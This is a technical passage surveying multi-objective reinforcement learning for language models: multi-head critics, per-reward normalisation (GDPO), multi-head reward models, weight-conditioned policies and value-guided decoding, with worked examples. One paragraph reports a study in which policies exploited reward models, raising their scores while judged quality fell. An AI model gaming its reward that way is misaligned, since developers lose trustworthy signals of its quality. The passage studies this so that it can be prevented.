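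Suppose a token in an answer to the tablet question lowers the helpfulness forecast from 6 to 5 and raises the harmlessness forecast from 4 to 7. With κ = 0, γ = 1 and no reward yet, the two advantages are −1 and +3, which combine to +1 at equal weights. A single critic's forecast would rise from 5 to 6, which is also +1. At w_help = 0.8, both calculations give −0.2. A developer can see this trade-off in the separate heads, but the policy gets the same update as it would with a single critic.

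The identity holds even when the forecasts are wrong. A single critic trained on R also has the same target as V_w, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If w is fixed and both critics are accurate, they lead to the same best policy, and adding heads cannot reach a policy in a dent of the Pareto front that scalarised training would miss. In practice, the two critics will make different errors. When γ and κ are both 1, these errors make the updates noisier without changing their average, but with a smaller κ they can also bias the updates.

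### Better forecasts from separate heads

One argument for separate heads is that they may forecast better. Robotics researchers tried them before the method reached language models. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to Hybrid Reward Architecture, a 2017 method for tasks with a fixed list of actions. Each of its heads made forecasts as if the agent would next take the action best for that head's own reward, so the forecasts were for different behaviours. Huang and colleagues made every head forecast reward under the policy actually in use, which the identity above also requires. They trained a two-legged robot on six rewards, for goals such as moving forward, staying upright and saving energy. With equal, fixed weights, the robot's total reward began to rise after about 4,000 practice episodes with a multi-head critic, compared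 with 6,000 with a single value. On three standard simulated tasks, the heads raised the final score by about 2%, 3% and 32%, though the last gain is uncertain because scores on that task varied so much between runs. When the robot had to climb slopes, the heads made hardly any difference.

The clearest recent test used an image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained the model with a critic that predicts the final reward from a partly finished picture. They used three equally weighted rewards and compared one head for all three with a separate head for each.

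| Critic | Match with the prompt (CLIP) | Predicted human preference (HPSv2.1) | Requested objects present (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2250 | 0.1727 | 0.1558 |
| One shared head | 0.2804 | 0.3138 | 0.4238 |
| Separate heads | 0.2896 | 0.3441 | 0.4986 |

All three scores are higher with separate heads, so the heads did more than shift the balance from one reward to another. Liang and colleagues explain that the rewards have different scales and depend on different features of the image, so a shared head learns slowly. The result is consistent with the identity, because every model trained for only 300 iterations and the shared head might have caught up with more training. The comparison doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, and the same gain may not appear in text.

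This explanation would not hold if the heads were linear layers on fixed features and training found the least-squares fit, because the weighted sum of the separate forecasts would then exactly equal the single forecast. Any improvement must come from the features that the shared network learns, from non-linear heads like those of Liang and colleagues, or from the way training balances the errors on different rewards.

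### When the weights or the updates change

Separate heads can also change the outcome when developers break one of the conditions behind the identity.

Time horizons are one such condition. A developer might want the politeness critic to predict reward only a few sentences ahead and the accuracy critic to predict it over the whole conversation. Giving the heads different values of γ does this, but their weighted sum no longer predicts a single reward with a single discount, and the best policy may change. Using different values of κ changes only the noise and bias of the updates, not the goal.

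Another condition is that w stays fixed. If developers limit the expected harm instead of giving it a fixed weight, they need a separate forecast of harm, and the weight on harm changes during training. Each change makes a single critic's forecasts wrong until it learns the new total. A multi-head critic can combine its existing forecasts using the new weights, though its heads still have to keep up with the changing policy. Huang and colleagues used this flexibility to give more weight to rewards that the robot already earned easily or that varied a lot. The robot learned to balance before it learned to walk forward, and its total reward started to rise after about 2,000 episodes instead of 4,000.

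Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, go further and change the effective weights at every token. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, trains language models with one critic head per reward. They argue that scalarised training can stall where the pushes from different rewards cancel, even though a better policy lies beyond a stretch where one reward has to fall for a while. Their method therefore softens the penalty when a token hurts one reward but helps the others. For each reward k, it calculates

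S_k = Σ_(j≠k) w_j·A_j / ‖w_(−k)‖

where ‖w_(−k)‖ is the length of the vector of the other weights. If A_k is negative and S_k is not, the method multiplies A_k by m_k = 2σ(−S_k/τ), where the temperature τ controls how quickly the penalty fades. In all other cases m_k = 1. The policy then trains on Σ_k w_k·m_k·A_k.

Suppose the first token of a dose has advantages of +2 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. At equal weights the ordinary sum is −0.5, so training makes the token less likely. With τ = 1, the mask shrinks the harmlessness penalty to 24% of its size, the sum becomes +0.64, and training makes the token more likely. Training with the mask can therefore favor a token that does more harm than good by the developer's own weights. With only two rewards, the weights cancel out of S_k, so giving harmlessness more weight doesn't make the mask stricter.

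Whether this leniency helps depends on why training has stalled. If the policy is stuck at a poor local solution, ignoring some penalties may free it. But opposing advantages can also cancel at the best policy for w, and the mask would then push the policy away from it. Tan and colleagues prove that training settles as the surplus S_k shrinks, under assumptions that rule out this second problem growing indefinitely. They report better average scores than rewarded soups, but the comparison tests the mask and the heads together.

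Munn and colleagues use the heads to give some rewards priority. They calculate a separate update direction g_k from each head's advantages. If the directions for a high-priority reward i and a low-priority reward j conflict, meaning that g_i·g_j is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the second:

g_j ← g_j − (g_j·g_i / ‖g_i‖²)·g_i

For robots, completing the task has priority over rewards for smooth or efficient movement. A developer of language models could give harmlessness priority in the same way, though no adjustment to a gradient guarantees a harmless policy. On 13 simulated robot tasks, the method improved on PPO by 4.6% on average, with larger gains where the rewards conflicted more. Munn and colleagues also apply PPO's limit on update size to each reward separately. The identity fails here too, because once a token's probability has risen by the permitted amount, positive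 advantages no longer contribute to the gradient but negative ones still do.

### Normalising each reward separately

Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch so that their standard deviation is 1. If developers do this after adding up the heads, only the size of the whole update changes. If they rescale each head first, each weight w_k becomes w_k/s_k, where s_k is the standard deviation of that head's advantages. If the helpfulness advantages are three times as widely spread as the harmlessness advantages, equal weights then favour harmlessness by 3 to 1. Munn and colleagues avoid this by dividing all the heads by the same number, to keep the relative sizes that the designer gave the rewards.

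In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice for training without a critic. GRPO replaces the critic's forecast with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. With K rewards, each reward can have its own average, so each prompt has K averages as its separate "values" and each answer gets K advantages. Unlike a critic, these averages don't provide a forecast for a half-written answer.

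Subtracting each of the K rewards' averages and then adding gives the same result as adding the rewards first and subtracting the average total. The order matters because GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO adds the rewards, subtracts the average total and divides. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) subtracts and divides for each reward separately, adds the results with weights w, and rescales over the whole batch.

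The simplest example from Liu and colleagues has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first answer gets neither reward, GRPO gives the second an advantage of 0.71 whether it gets one reward or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. Their example with three answers is less convincing. The rewards are (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so the totals are all 1 and GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but at equal weights its two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added.

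The effect is easier to see when failures are rare. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to the tablet question. Eight are helpful, and one of those eight is harmful. The table shows the advantages before GDPO's final rescaling, with each reward counted once.

| Answer | Number | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 7 | +1.10 | +1.22 |
| Unhelpful and harmless | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
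| Helpful and harmful | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GRPO gives the dangerous answer the same score as a useless one, because each earns one reward, while GDPO gives the dangerous answer a distinct score. However, a learned reward model may give 16 harmless answers slightly different harmlessness scores for no good reason, and GDPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge those differences until they counted as much as real differences in helpfulness. Liu and colleagues tested only rewards that a program can check.

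Their first test trained models to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and one for the required format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, against 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division produced no correctly formatted answers, probably because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format reward had little influence. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, describes a similar weakness in standard GRPO, where a reward that varies widely can dominate the others despite their weights. Other researchers have since used GDPO, for example to train search agents in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

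The second test used mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.4% of the problems from AIME, a hard competition, but 85.6% of its answers were too long. GDPO reduced the share of overlong answers to 0.2% and accuracy to 53.1%, while GRPO reduced them to 2.1% and 50.2%. GDPO kept more answers within the limit in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, but accuracy was mixed for the two larger models, with GRPO slightly ahead on several sets. With a third reward for code that runs without crashing, GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers than GRPO, at about the same rate of passed tests.

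Even with normalisation, changing a reward's weight didn't reliably change the policy's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed, and it took a weight of 0.25 to produce a clear effect. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, so the policy learned it first almost regardless of the weight. Changing the reward worked better. When an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, to 12.3%. Changing the weight then had a more predictable effect. If w has little influence, a developer may therefore need to redefine a reward before trying more weights.

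### Reward models with several heads

All these methods need a separate score for each criterion. Wu and colleagues trained three networks to get these scores, but one network with several heads can produce them with less compute.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 heads for criteria such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The heads learn from ratings on a scale instead of choices between two answers. This preserves information, because a pair of answers rated 5 and 1 looks the same as a pair rated 3 and 2 once the ratings are reduced to "better" and "worse". Wang and colleagues froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and trained a linear layer on top to predict the ratings.

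A second small network, the gate, reads the prompt and chooses the weights for the 19 scores. It can give safety a large weight on a dangerous request and a small one on a maths problem. Most of the scores also rise with an answer's length, so the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen to remove the correlation on a reference set of answers. The final reward is

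R = Σ_k g_k(prompt) · (r_k − c_k·r_verbosity)

where g_k is the gate's weight and c_k the correction. The gate learns its weights from ordinary pairwise choices, so annotators' preferences determine the trade-off and developers don't set w themselves. Because these weights depend on the prompt, *reward-lens* (2026), which presents tools for examining reward models, warns against describing ArmoRM by any single direction in the network.

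On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The ordinary reward model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The separate heads may not account for all of the improvement, since ArmoRM also had new rating data and a gate.

Ratings on several criteria are expensive to collect, so multi-head reward models can be weaker than ordinary ones trained on many more pairwise choices. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, therefore train both kinds of head on one shared network. One head learns from pairwise choices, and the others learn from ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The two datasets don't need to contain the same prompts.

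Zhang and colleagues tested whether a policy could exploit this reward model on prompts unlike those in its training data, using a larger reward model to judge true quality. Ordinary reward models and several earlier remedies failed in at least one of the tests, as the policy's score kept rising while its judged quality fell. The joint model was harder to exploit, even when only its pairwise head scored the answers. Training on the other criteria had apparently improved the features that all the heads share. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high pairwise score guarantees a minimum for the average of the other scores. One of those scores could still be very low, so a developer worried about harmlessness would still have to check the harmlessness head.

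IntelliReward, a newer model from *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), uses larger heads to judge questions that reviewers might ask about a scientific paper. Experts labelled 572 questions for whether they took effort, cited evidence and engaged with the paper's content. The researchers froze a 20-billion-parameter language model and gave each criterion its own small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The heads agreed with the experts on 72% of labels on average, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Simpler heads reached 65%, and training the whole network as well added only one percentage point.

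Sharma and colleagues then add the three yes-or-no judgements to get a reward from 0 to 3, and train a question-writing model on that total. If both cite evidence, a question that took effort but ignored the paper's content gets the same reward as one that engaged with the content but took no effort. The reward model's separate judgements already distinguish these cases, and a method like GDPO could use them separately without new annotation.

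## The case for value-based methods that can be adjusted after training

The main drawback of scalarised training is that every new w needs a new run, even when the critic has separate heads. Researchers who prefer to keep rewards and values separate have found two ways to avoid this without averaging models. Some give the policy w as an input and train it on many settings of w at once. Others leave the policy unchanged and use separate value predictions to steer it during generation.

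### Putting the weights in the prompt

He and colleagues call their method multi-objective control (MOC). They started from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and first trained it on example answers. They then put the preference weights in front of every prompt as text, with a marker for each reward followed by its weight. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and, for each one, a w from a fixed list. With two rewards the list has 11 entries, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.
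2. Let the policy answer each prompt with its weights in front.
3. Score each answer with every reward model.
4. Calculate one advantage per reward, using a critic with one value head for each.
5. Update the policy on a combination of these advantages, and update the heads on the new answers.

The value heads are small two-layer networks on top of the language model, so they receive the weights w along with the prompt. This is necessary because the text the policy generates depends on w. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the same reason for conditioning its critic on w in simulated control tasks.

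He and colleagues cover the whole list of weights in one training run, which they say takes a similar amount of computation to RLHF with a single reward. They fitted the training on one graphics card by using LoRA and storing the model in 8-bit numbers.

### A target for each reward

The simplest way to train such a policy is to maximise the weighted sum of the rewards for whatever w is in the prompt. He et al. use a simulated fisherman to show how this can go wrong. The fisherman has 200 steps, and on each he either fishes or gathers wood, with a 50% chance of success. However he divides his time, his fish and wood add up to about 100, so the Pareto front is a straight line. If wood has even slightly more weight than fish, the weighted sum is highest when he gathers only wood. Someone who sets the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 probably wants a 70–30 split, but maximising the weighted sum yields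 only the resource weighted 0.7. PPO runs with nine different weights mostly ended up with one reward dominating.

MOC therefore has a second goal, which is for the average rewards to match the weights themselves. It subtracts a penalty:

penalty = max(0, MSE(average rewards, w) − φ)

MSE is the mean squared error between the two lists of numbers, and φ is a tolerance, set to 0.1. The penalty pushes the average of reward k toward its target, w_k, in proportion to the gap between them. It therefore lowers a reward that is above its target, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning more of a reward is always better.

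Comparing a reward with a weight makes sense only if both are on the same scale. Reward models trained on pairwise choices have no natural zero, and some spread their scores more widely than others. He and colleagues therefore convert each score r to

(r − mean) / (2 · standard deviation) + 1

using the mean and standard deviation of the scores seen so far in training. An average score becomes 1, and a score two standard deviations below average becomes 0. So a weight of 1 asks for an average reward, a weight of 0.5 asks for one standard deviation below average, and a weight of 0 asks for two. Because the weights sum to one, the penalty never asks for more than an average reward on anything, and at equal weights it asks for less than average on both. Any pressure to do better than that has to come from the weighted sum.

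He and colleagues tested each goal alone on another seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5. The rank correlation in the table (Kendall's τ) is 1 if the policy's trade-offs fall in exactly the same order as the requested weights, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Training goal | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.9 | 0.96 |
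| Weighted sum only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

The low hypervolume in the last row is expected given the targets. The correlation is more surprising, since the penalty is supposed to tie the rewards to the weights. One possible reason is that the penalty pulls rewards down, which lowers the running average and, with it, the targets.

### Balancing the two goals

MOC recalculates the balance between its two goals during training. Let a be the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the weighted reward, and b the direction that reduces the penalty. The method looks for the c between 0 and 1 that makes the combination c·a + (1 − c)·b as short as possible. With only two directions there is an exact formula:

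c = (b − a)·b / ‖a − b‖², cut off at 0 and 1

For example, a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 1) have opposite signs for the first parameter and the same sign for the second. The formula gives c = 0.25 and a combined step of (0, 1), so the opposing parts cancel and the step makes progress on both goals. By a 2009 result, the shortest combination always makes progress on both goals unless it is zero, in which case no small step can improve both.

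With a language model, calculating a and b exactly would take a separate backward pass through the network for each reward and one more for the penalty. He and colleagues replace them with quantities that PPO has already worked out:

a ≈ Σ_k w_k · I(A_k) and b ≈ −Σ_k (R_k − w_k) · I(A_k)

Here R_k is the normalised reward, and I(A_k) is the advantage for reward k, or zero where PPO's limit on update size blocks the update. When the rewards are within the tolerance, b is zero. The paper proves that the length of the true combination is at most the length of this easier-to-compute one times a factor that doesn't depend on c. Minimising this upper bound doesn't necessarily minimise the true length, so the guarantee of progress on both goals is only approximate.

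The normalisation can also make the two goals cancel. Suppose the weights are equal and both rewards are exactly average, so that R_k = 1 and w_k = 0.5. Then b = −a, the formula gives c = 0.5, and the update is zero. Exact cancellation should be rare because individual answers vary around the average, but the example shows that the penalty can directly oppose improvement.

### Weights the policy has not seen

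He and colleagues tested MOC on four random groups of reward weights that were not used in training. They tried each group on two pairs of rewards, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. In all eight tests, the policy put its trade-offs in the right order and had a higher hypervolume (between 13.3 and 19.7) than Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method. MOC also had the higher hypervolume on the weights used in training.

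These tests were not very hard. Rewards-in-Context had rank correlations of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the steps of 0.2 suggest that each group contained only five weights. The training list also had an entry every 0.1, so every new pair of weights was within 0.05 of a trained one. He and colleagues call this interpolation, and add that extrapolation can't arise in their setup because the list includes both extremes and every valid w lies between them.

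That is true of their list, but a developer might choose a narrower one. Suppose a company trains a policy only with harmlessness weights between 0.5 and 1, and a customer later asks for 0.2. The policy was never trained on that weight, so it may behave as it did at 0.5 or behave erratically. Covering the whole range also gets harder as rewards are added. With three rewards and 11 test weights, the correlation between each weight and its own reward averaged 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. Part of the drop may come from the measure, since a reward can also change when the other two weights change.

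Reward models did all the scoring in these tests, and the ones for helpfulness and harmlessness were based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One sample prompt in the paper asks how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. The policy recommends a really big hat when all the weight is on humour, and approaching slowly or distracting the crocodile with food when all the weight is on helpfulness. The weights clearly changed the answer, but few people would call the second one helpful.

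### Other ways to condition a policy

*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, 2024), or CLP, is closely related to the rewarded soup. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that CLP keeps some separate parameters for each reward and mixes them according to w. Unlike a soup, it also mixes them during training. Each step draws a random w and trains the model on several rewards at once under that mixture, so training improves the mixtures themselves. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the weights act on the attention layers, which relate each word to the words before it. That paper uses the same kind of conditioning to make a model's sensitivity to risk adjustable.

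Wang reports that, in experiments on two summarisation datasets, CLP dominated existing multi-objective training methods. Gupta and colleagues add that also putting w in the prompt can make the model respond better to w. *Conditioned Language Policy*, another version of the same paper, says that developers don't need to maintain several models but do need to keep the parameters specific to each reward. Gupta and colleagues object that a service would also have to mix these parameters again for every user with a different w.

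Rewards-in-Context, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024, uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. Its developers score answers with the reward models, write the scores into the prompts, and teach the policy which answers go with which scores. The policy then writes new answers and is trained further on the best ones. When someone supplies a w, a mapping converts it into the scores to request in the prompt, whereas MOC's prompt contains the importance of each reward. According to He and colleagues, copying scored answers lacks an explicit push towards better ones. This criticism fits Gupta and colleagues' training curves for summaries, where the method soon produced a wide range of trade-offs but more training didn't raise the rewards much.

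Gupta and colleagues' own method is a version of direct preference optimization (DPO). They write a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the prompt, sample two answers from the current policy, and score both with every reward model. The answer with the higher weighted score becomes the better one, y⁺, and the other becomes y⁻. Training then reduces

−log σ( β·log[P(y⁺)/P_start(y⁺)] − β·log[P(y⁻)/P_start(y⁻)] )

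where P is the policy's probability for an answer and P_start is the starting model's. This makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, and β plays the same part as in the KL penalty.

There is no critic here, only separate scores, and the ranking discards how far apart the two answers were.

| Method | Where the preference enters | What the policy learns from |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | Prompt, as weights | One advantage per reward, plus a penalty for missing the targets |
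| CLP | Parameters, and optionally the prompt | Rewards weighted by a randomly drawn w |
| Rewards-in-Context | Prompt, as desired scores | Scored answers to copy |
| Conditioned online DPO | Prompt, as weights | Pairs ranked by weighted score |

Gupta and colleagues tested their method on helpfulness against harmlessness and on two measures of summary quality, using two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. With about the same amount of training, their method dominated rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a policy trained by reinforcement learning with w in the prompt. The exception was a soup of two models each trained with online DPO, which reached the highest score on each single reward and covered a wide range, but gave worse trade-offs between the two. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to each model's poor performance on the other's reward. When a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared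 the answers, the conditioned DPO policy beat the rival methods by 3 to 15 percentage points.

One of their prompts is a question about how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the DPO policy advises against it and lists the risks, while the policy trained by reinforcement learning suggests making up a résumé. Both decline to help at a weight of 0.2.

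### When a policy ignores its weights

A conditioned policy can learn to pay little attention to w. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes policies that settle on one safe average behaviour for every preference. Its remedy is to compare the policy's behaviour under w with its behaviour under a slightly different w′, and to add this penalty:

( KL(policy under w ‖ policy under w′) − α·‖w − w′‖ )²

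where ‖w − w′‖ adds up the changes in the individual weights and α is a constant. The penalty is zero when the change in behaviour is in proportion to the change in the weights. The paper tested this only on control tasks.

Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of training weights can cause a similar collapse. They drew w from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one setting that controls whether the draws are mostly near the extremes, evenly spread, or mostly near the middle. With many extreme weights, the assistant could be helpful or harmless but couldn't combine the two. Compromises appeared when the researchers drew more weights from the middle, so the cause wasn't a dent in the Pareto front, which produces a similar jump from refusal to full answer. On summaries, too many middling weights caused the problem, and the policy wrote much the same summary whatever weights it was given.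 Evenly spread draws worked best for the assistant, and draws leaning slightly towards the extremes worked best for summaries. Developers may therefore have to find the right distribution by trial for each new set of rewards.

Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) had less success with the same method in *MAVIS*, where they trained conditioned DPO policies from Llama-2 models. The policies sometimes reached trade-offs as good as any in the study, but responded to w far less reliably than the alternatives. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the trade-offs were evenly spaced. The two groups used different models and software, and because the distribution of training weights matters so much, a small difference in setup could explain the disagreement.

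Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum alone did poorly in two independent tests. Gupta and colleagues found it less responsive to w than DPO, and MOC's rank correlation fell to 0.56 without the penalty. Writing w into the prompt may therefore not be enough by itself, although Gupta and colleagues got DPO to work without a penalty. They still caution that the weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them". Adding a new criterion also means retraining the policy, since it was trained only on prompts with the original list.

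### Steering the model while it writes

Value-guided decoding leaves the policy's parameters alone. It relies on a known solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best possible policy gives each complete answer a probability proportional to

P_start(answer) · exp(reward / β)

Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, but a model writes one token at a time, and a value model can forecast the final reward from the text so far. With one forecast V_k per reward, each candidate for the next token gets a probability proportional to

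P_start(token) · exp( Σ_k w_k · V_k(text + token) / β )

The preference weights appear only in this sum, so a user can change them between answers without any training. For example, the model might have three candidates for the first word of its reply to the tablet question. The forecasts below are made up, and β is 1.

| First word | Starting model | Forecasts (helpful, harmless) | At w_help = 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
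|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take" | 60% | 8, 2 | 3% | 29% | 78% |
| "Don't" | 30% | 6, 7 | 60% | 66% | 21% |
| "Sorry" | 10% | 1, 9 | 37% | 5% | under 1% |

After choosing a word, the system repeats the calculation for the next one.

Some early systems used ordinary reward models, which can't predict what the policy will write next. Controlled Decoding, published by Mudgal and colleagues in 2024, used a value model that predicts the reward an answer will get if the starting model finishes it. Many systems of this kind save time by running the value model only after each chunk of text. The policy generates several versions of the next chunk, and the system keeps the one the value model scores highest. Each chunk can therefore be no better than the best version the policy generated.

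### Forecasts for text the model rarely writes

A forecast based on the starting model's own habits has a weakness. Suppose that after one opening word, the starting model recommends a pharmacist 5% of the time, for a weighted score of 9, and otherwise gives a vague warning that scores 4. The average is 4.25. Another opening always leads to a score of 5, so the value model prefers it. But the steering continues after the first word, and it would make the pharmacist far more likely than 5%. The correct forecast for an ideally steered policy, after subtracting the KL charge, is

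β · log( average of exp(score / β) )

With β = 1 this comes to 6.1, so the first opening was the better choice.

A 2025 method estimates such values from the starting model's own answers. The result depends heavily on rare high scores, which are the hardest to observe. If a researcher samples 20 continuations in this example, there is a 36% chance that none of them mentions the pharmacist. Carleton and colleagues therefore train each value model in rounds. They begin with answers from the starting model, then use the value model to steer the next batch of answers, retrain it on those, and repeat. This makes rare good answers more common in the data.

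To forecast the reward for half-written text, they branch each answer at random points, forming a tree of continuations. The reward model scores every complete answer, and each unfinished one gets the average score of the complete answers that continue from it. For a single reward, they prove that the steered policy improves with each round if the forecasts are exact.

MAVIS steers Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters using small value models, one per reward, each trained for one to four rounds. It reached better trade-offs than rewarded soups and than mixing the outputs of separately trained policies, and it matched or beat scalarised PPO. These comparisons deserve some caution, because the researchers kept adding rounds until MAVIS scored higher than the rival methods on the test prompts, at a similar or smaller distance from the starting model. In a separate comparison with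 equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, another language model, used as a judge, chose MAVIS over the soups 67.5% of the time with the smaller Llama and 62% with the larger one. It chose MAVIS over conditioned DPO 35.5% of the time with the smaller Llama and 62% with the larger one.

### Value models trained apart or together

Carleton and colleagues train each value model on answers steered towards its own reward alone, but adding up forecasts is exact only when all of them describe the same future behaviour. Suppose that after some opening, the starting model gives the full answer, at (9, 1), half the time and refuses, at (1, 9), the other half. The helpfulness model, trained on answers steered towards helpfulness, forecasts about 8.3, and the harmlessness model, trained on answers steered towards harmlessness, also forecasts about 8.3. At equal weights the opening appears to be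 worth 8.3, although every answer it can lead to has a weighted score of 5. It is therefore wrongly ranked above an opening that reliably leads to the careful answer, at (7, 7), which has a forecast of 7. Value models trained on the starting model's own answers would avoid this error, because both would forecast 5 for the first opening.

In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to GenARM, an earlier method that also trains a separate guide for each criterion. They argue that because the guides are trained independently, their combined guidance may not match the preference the user asked for. PARM replaces these guides with a single one that receives w as an input, so it is both a conditioned model and a form of guided decoding.

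The guide in both methods is a language model. It learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and its log-probability for a token is that token's score. Lin and colleagues extend LoRA so that one guide can respond to w. Ordinary LoRA adds a correction B·A to a layer's weights, where B and A are thin matrices that share a small dimension r. PARM instead adds B·W(w)·A, where W is an r-by-r matrix. Part of W is the same for every preference, and a linear layer calculates the rest from w. Changing the preference therefore changes at most r² numbers per layer, compared with the billions in the full model.

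Carleton and colleagues compared MAVIS and PARM, using each to steer Alpaca 7B. With all the weight on one reward, MAVIS scored 36% higher than PARM on helpfulness and 22% higher on harmlessness, and its Pareto front lay beyond most of PARM's. With equal weights, a language model judging the answers preferred MAVIS in only 52% of 200 comparisons, close to chance. This pattern would be expected if separately trained forecasts do well alone and less well in combination. But MAVIS also benefited from several rounds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training the guides together.

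Separate value models are easier to extend. A developer can add politeness to MAVIS by training one more small model without changing the others, while PARM, like any conditioned policy, needs retraining.

### The cost of each token

A soup with fixed coefficients or a policy with w in its prompt needs one pass through one network per token, while guided decoding needs more. MAVIS scores only the k tokens to which the starting model assigns the highest probability, but it has to run each value model once per candidate, on the text with that candidate added. The table gives the number of extra passes for N rewards.

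| Guide | Extra passes per token | With 2 rewards and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MAVIS, one value model per reward | k · N | 20 |
| One value network with N heads | k | 10 |
| GenARM, one guide per reward | N | 2 |
| PARM, one guide in total | 1 | 1 |

GenARM and PARM need few passes because a language model produces probabilities for every possible next token at once. A value model could also be built to score the whole vocabulary in one pass, but Carleton and colleagues suspect such a model would be much harder to train on limited data.

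The added computation also depends on the guide's size. MAVIS uses value models with about 1.1 billion parameters, so 20 passes take roughly three times as much arithmetic as one pass through a 7-billion-parameter policy. The passes can run in parallel, so the delay grows less than the arithmetic does. A PARM guide as large as the policy doubles the arithmetic. When Lin and colleagues steered a 65-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter guide, the guide added only about 11%. Guided decoding is most attractive when the model is too expensive to retrain and the guide is small by comparison.

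Scoring only the k most likely words reduces computation, but it also limits how much the value models can steer the output. If the word that would lead to the pharmacist isn't among those k, the value models never score it.

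## When averaged policies match the policy trained on the averaged reward

Rewarded soups and most of the adjustable methods are meant to give a user roughly the policy that a scalarised run with that user's w would produce, without doing that run. In simple cases we can check exactly whether averaging achieves this, because the formula behind value-guided decoding also gives the policy that a perfect scalarised run would reach.

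### The best policy for a weighted reward

Write P_start(y) for the probability that the starting model gives the complete answer y, and π(y) for the same probability under the policy in training. RLHF maximises the average, over answers from π, of

R(y) − β·log(π(y) / P_start(y))

Define π*(y) = P_start(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/P_start(y)) + β·log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

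β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π* is the best policy, and any other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π*.

Now suppose that developers train one copy on each reward, from the same starting model and with the same β, and that each copy reaches its optimum π_k. The optimum for the weighted reward is

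π_w(y) ∝ P_start(y)·exp(Σ w_k·R_k(y)/β) ∝ π_1(y)^w_1 · … · π_N(y)^w_N

The last step works because the weights add up to one, so the powers of P_start multiply to P_start. The result is a weighted geometric mean of the copies' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. The table shows this calculation for the tablet question, with β = 2, equal weights and a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time.

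| Answer | Helpful copy | Harmless copy | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer (9, 1) | 72% | 1% | 37% | 21% |
| Refusal (1, 9) | 1% | 72% | 37% | 21% |
| Careful, done well (7, 7) | 27% | 27% | 27% | 58% |

Scalarised training at equal weights would also produce a model that gives the careful answer 58% of the time. Neither copy gives this answer often, but it is the only one that is reasonably likely under both.

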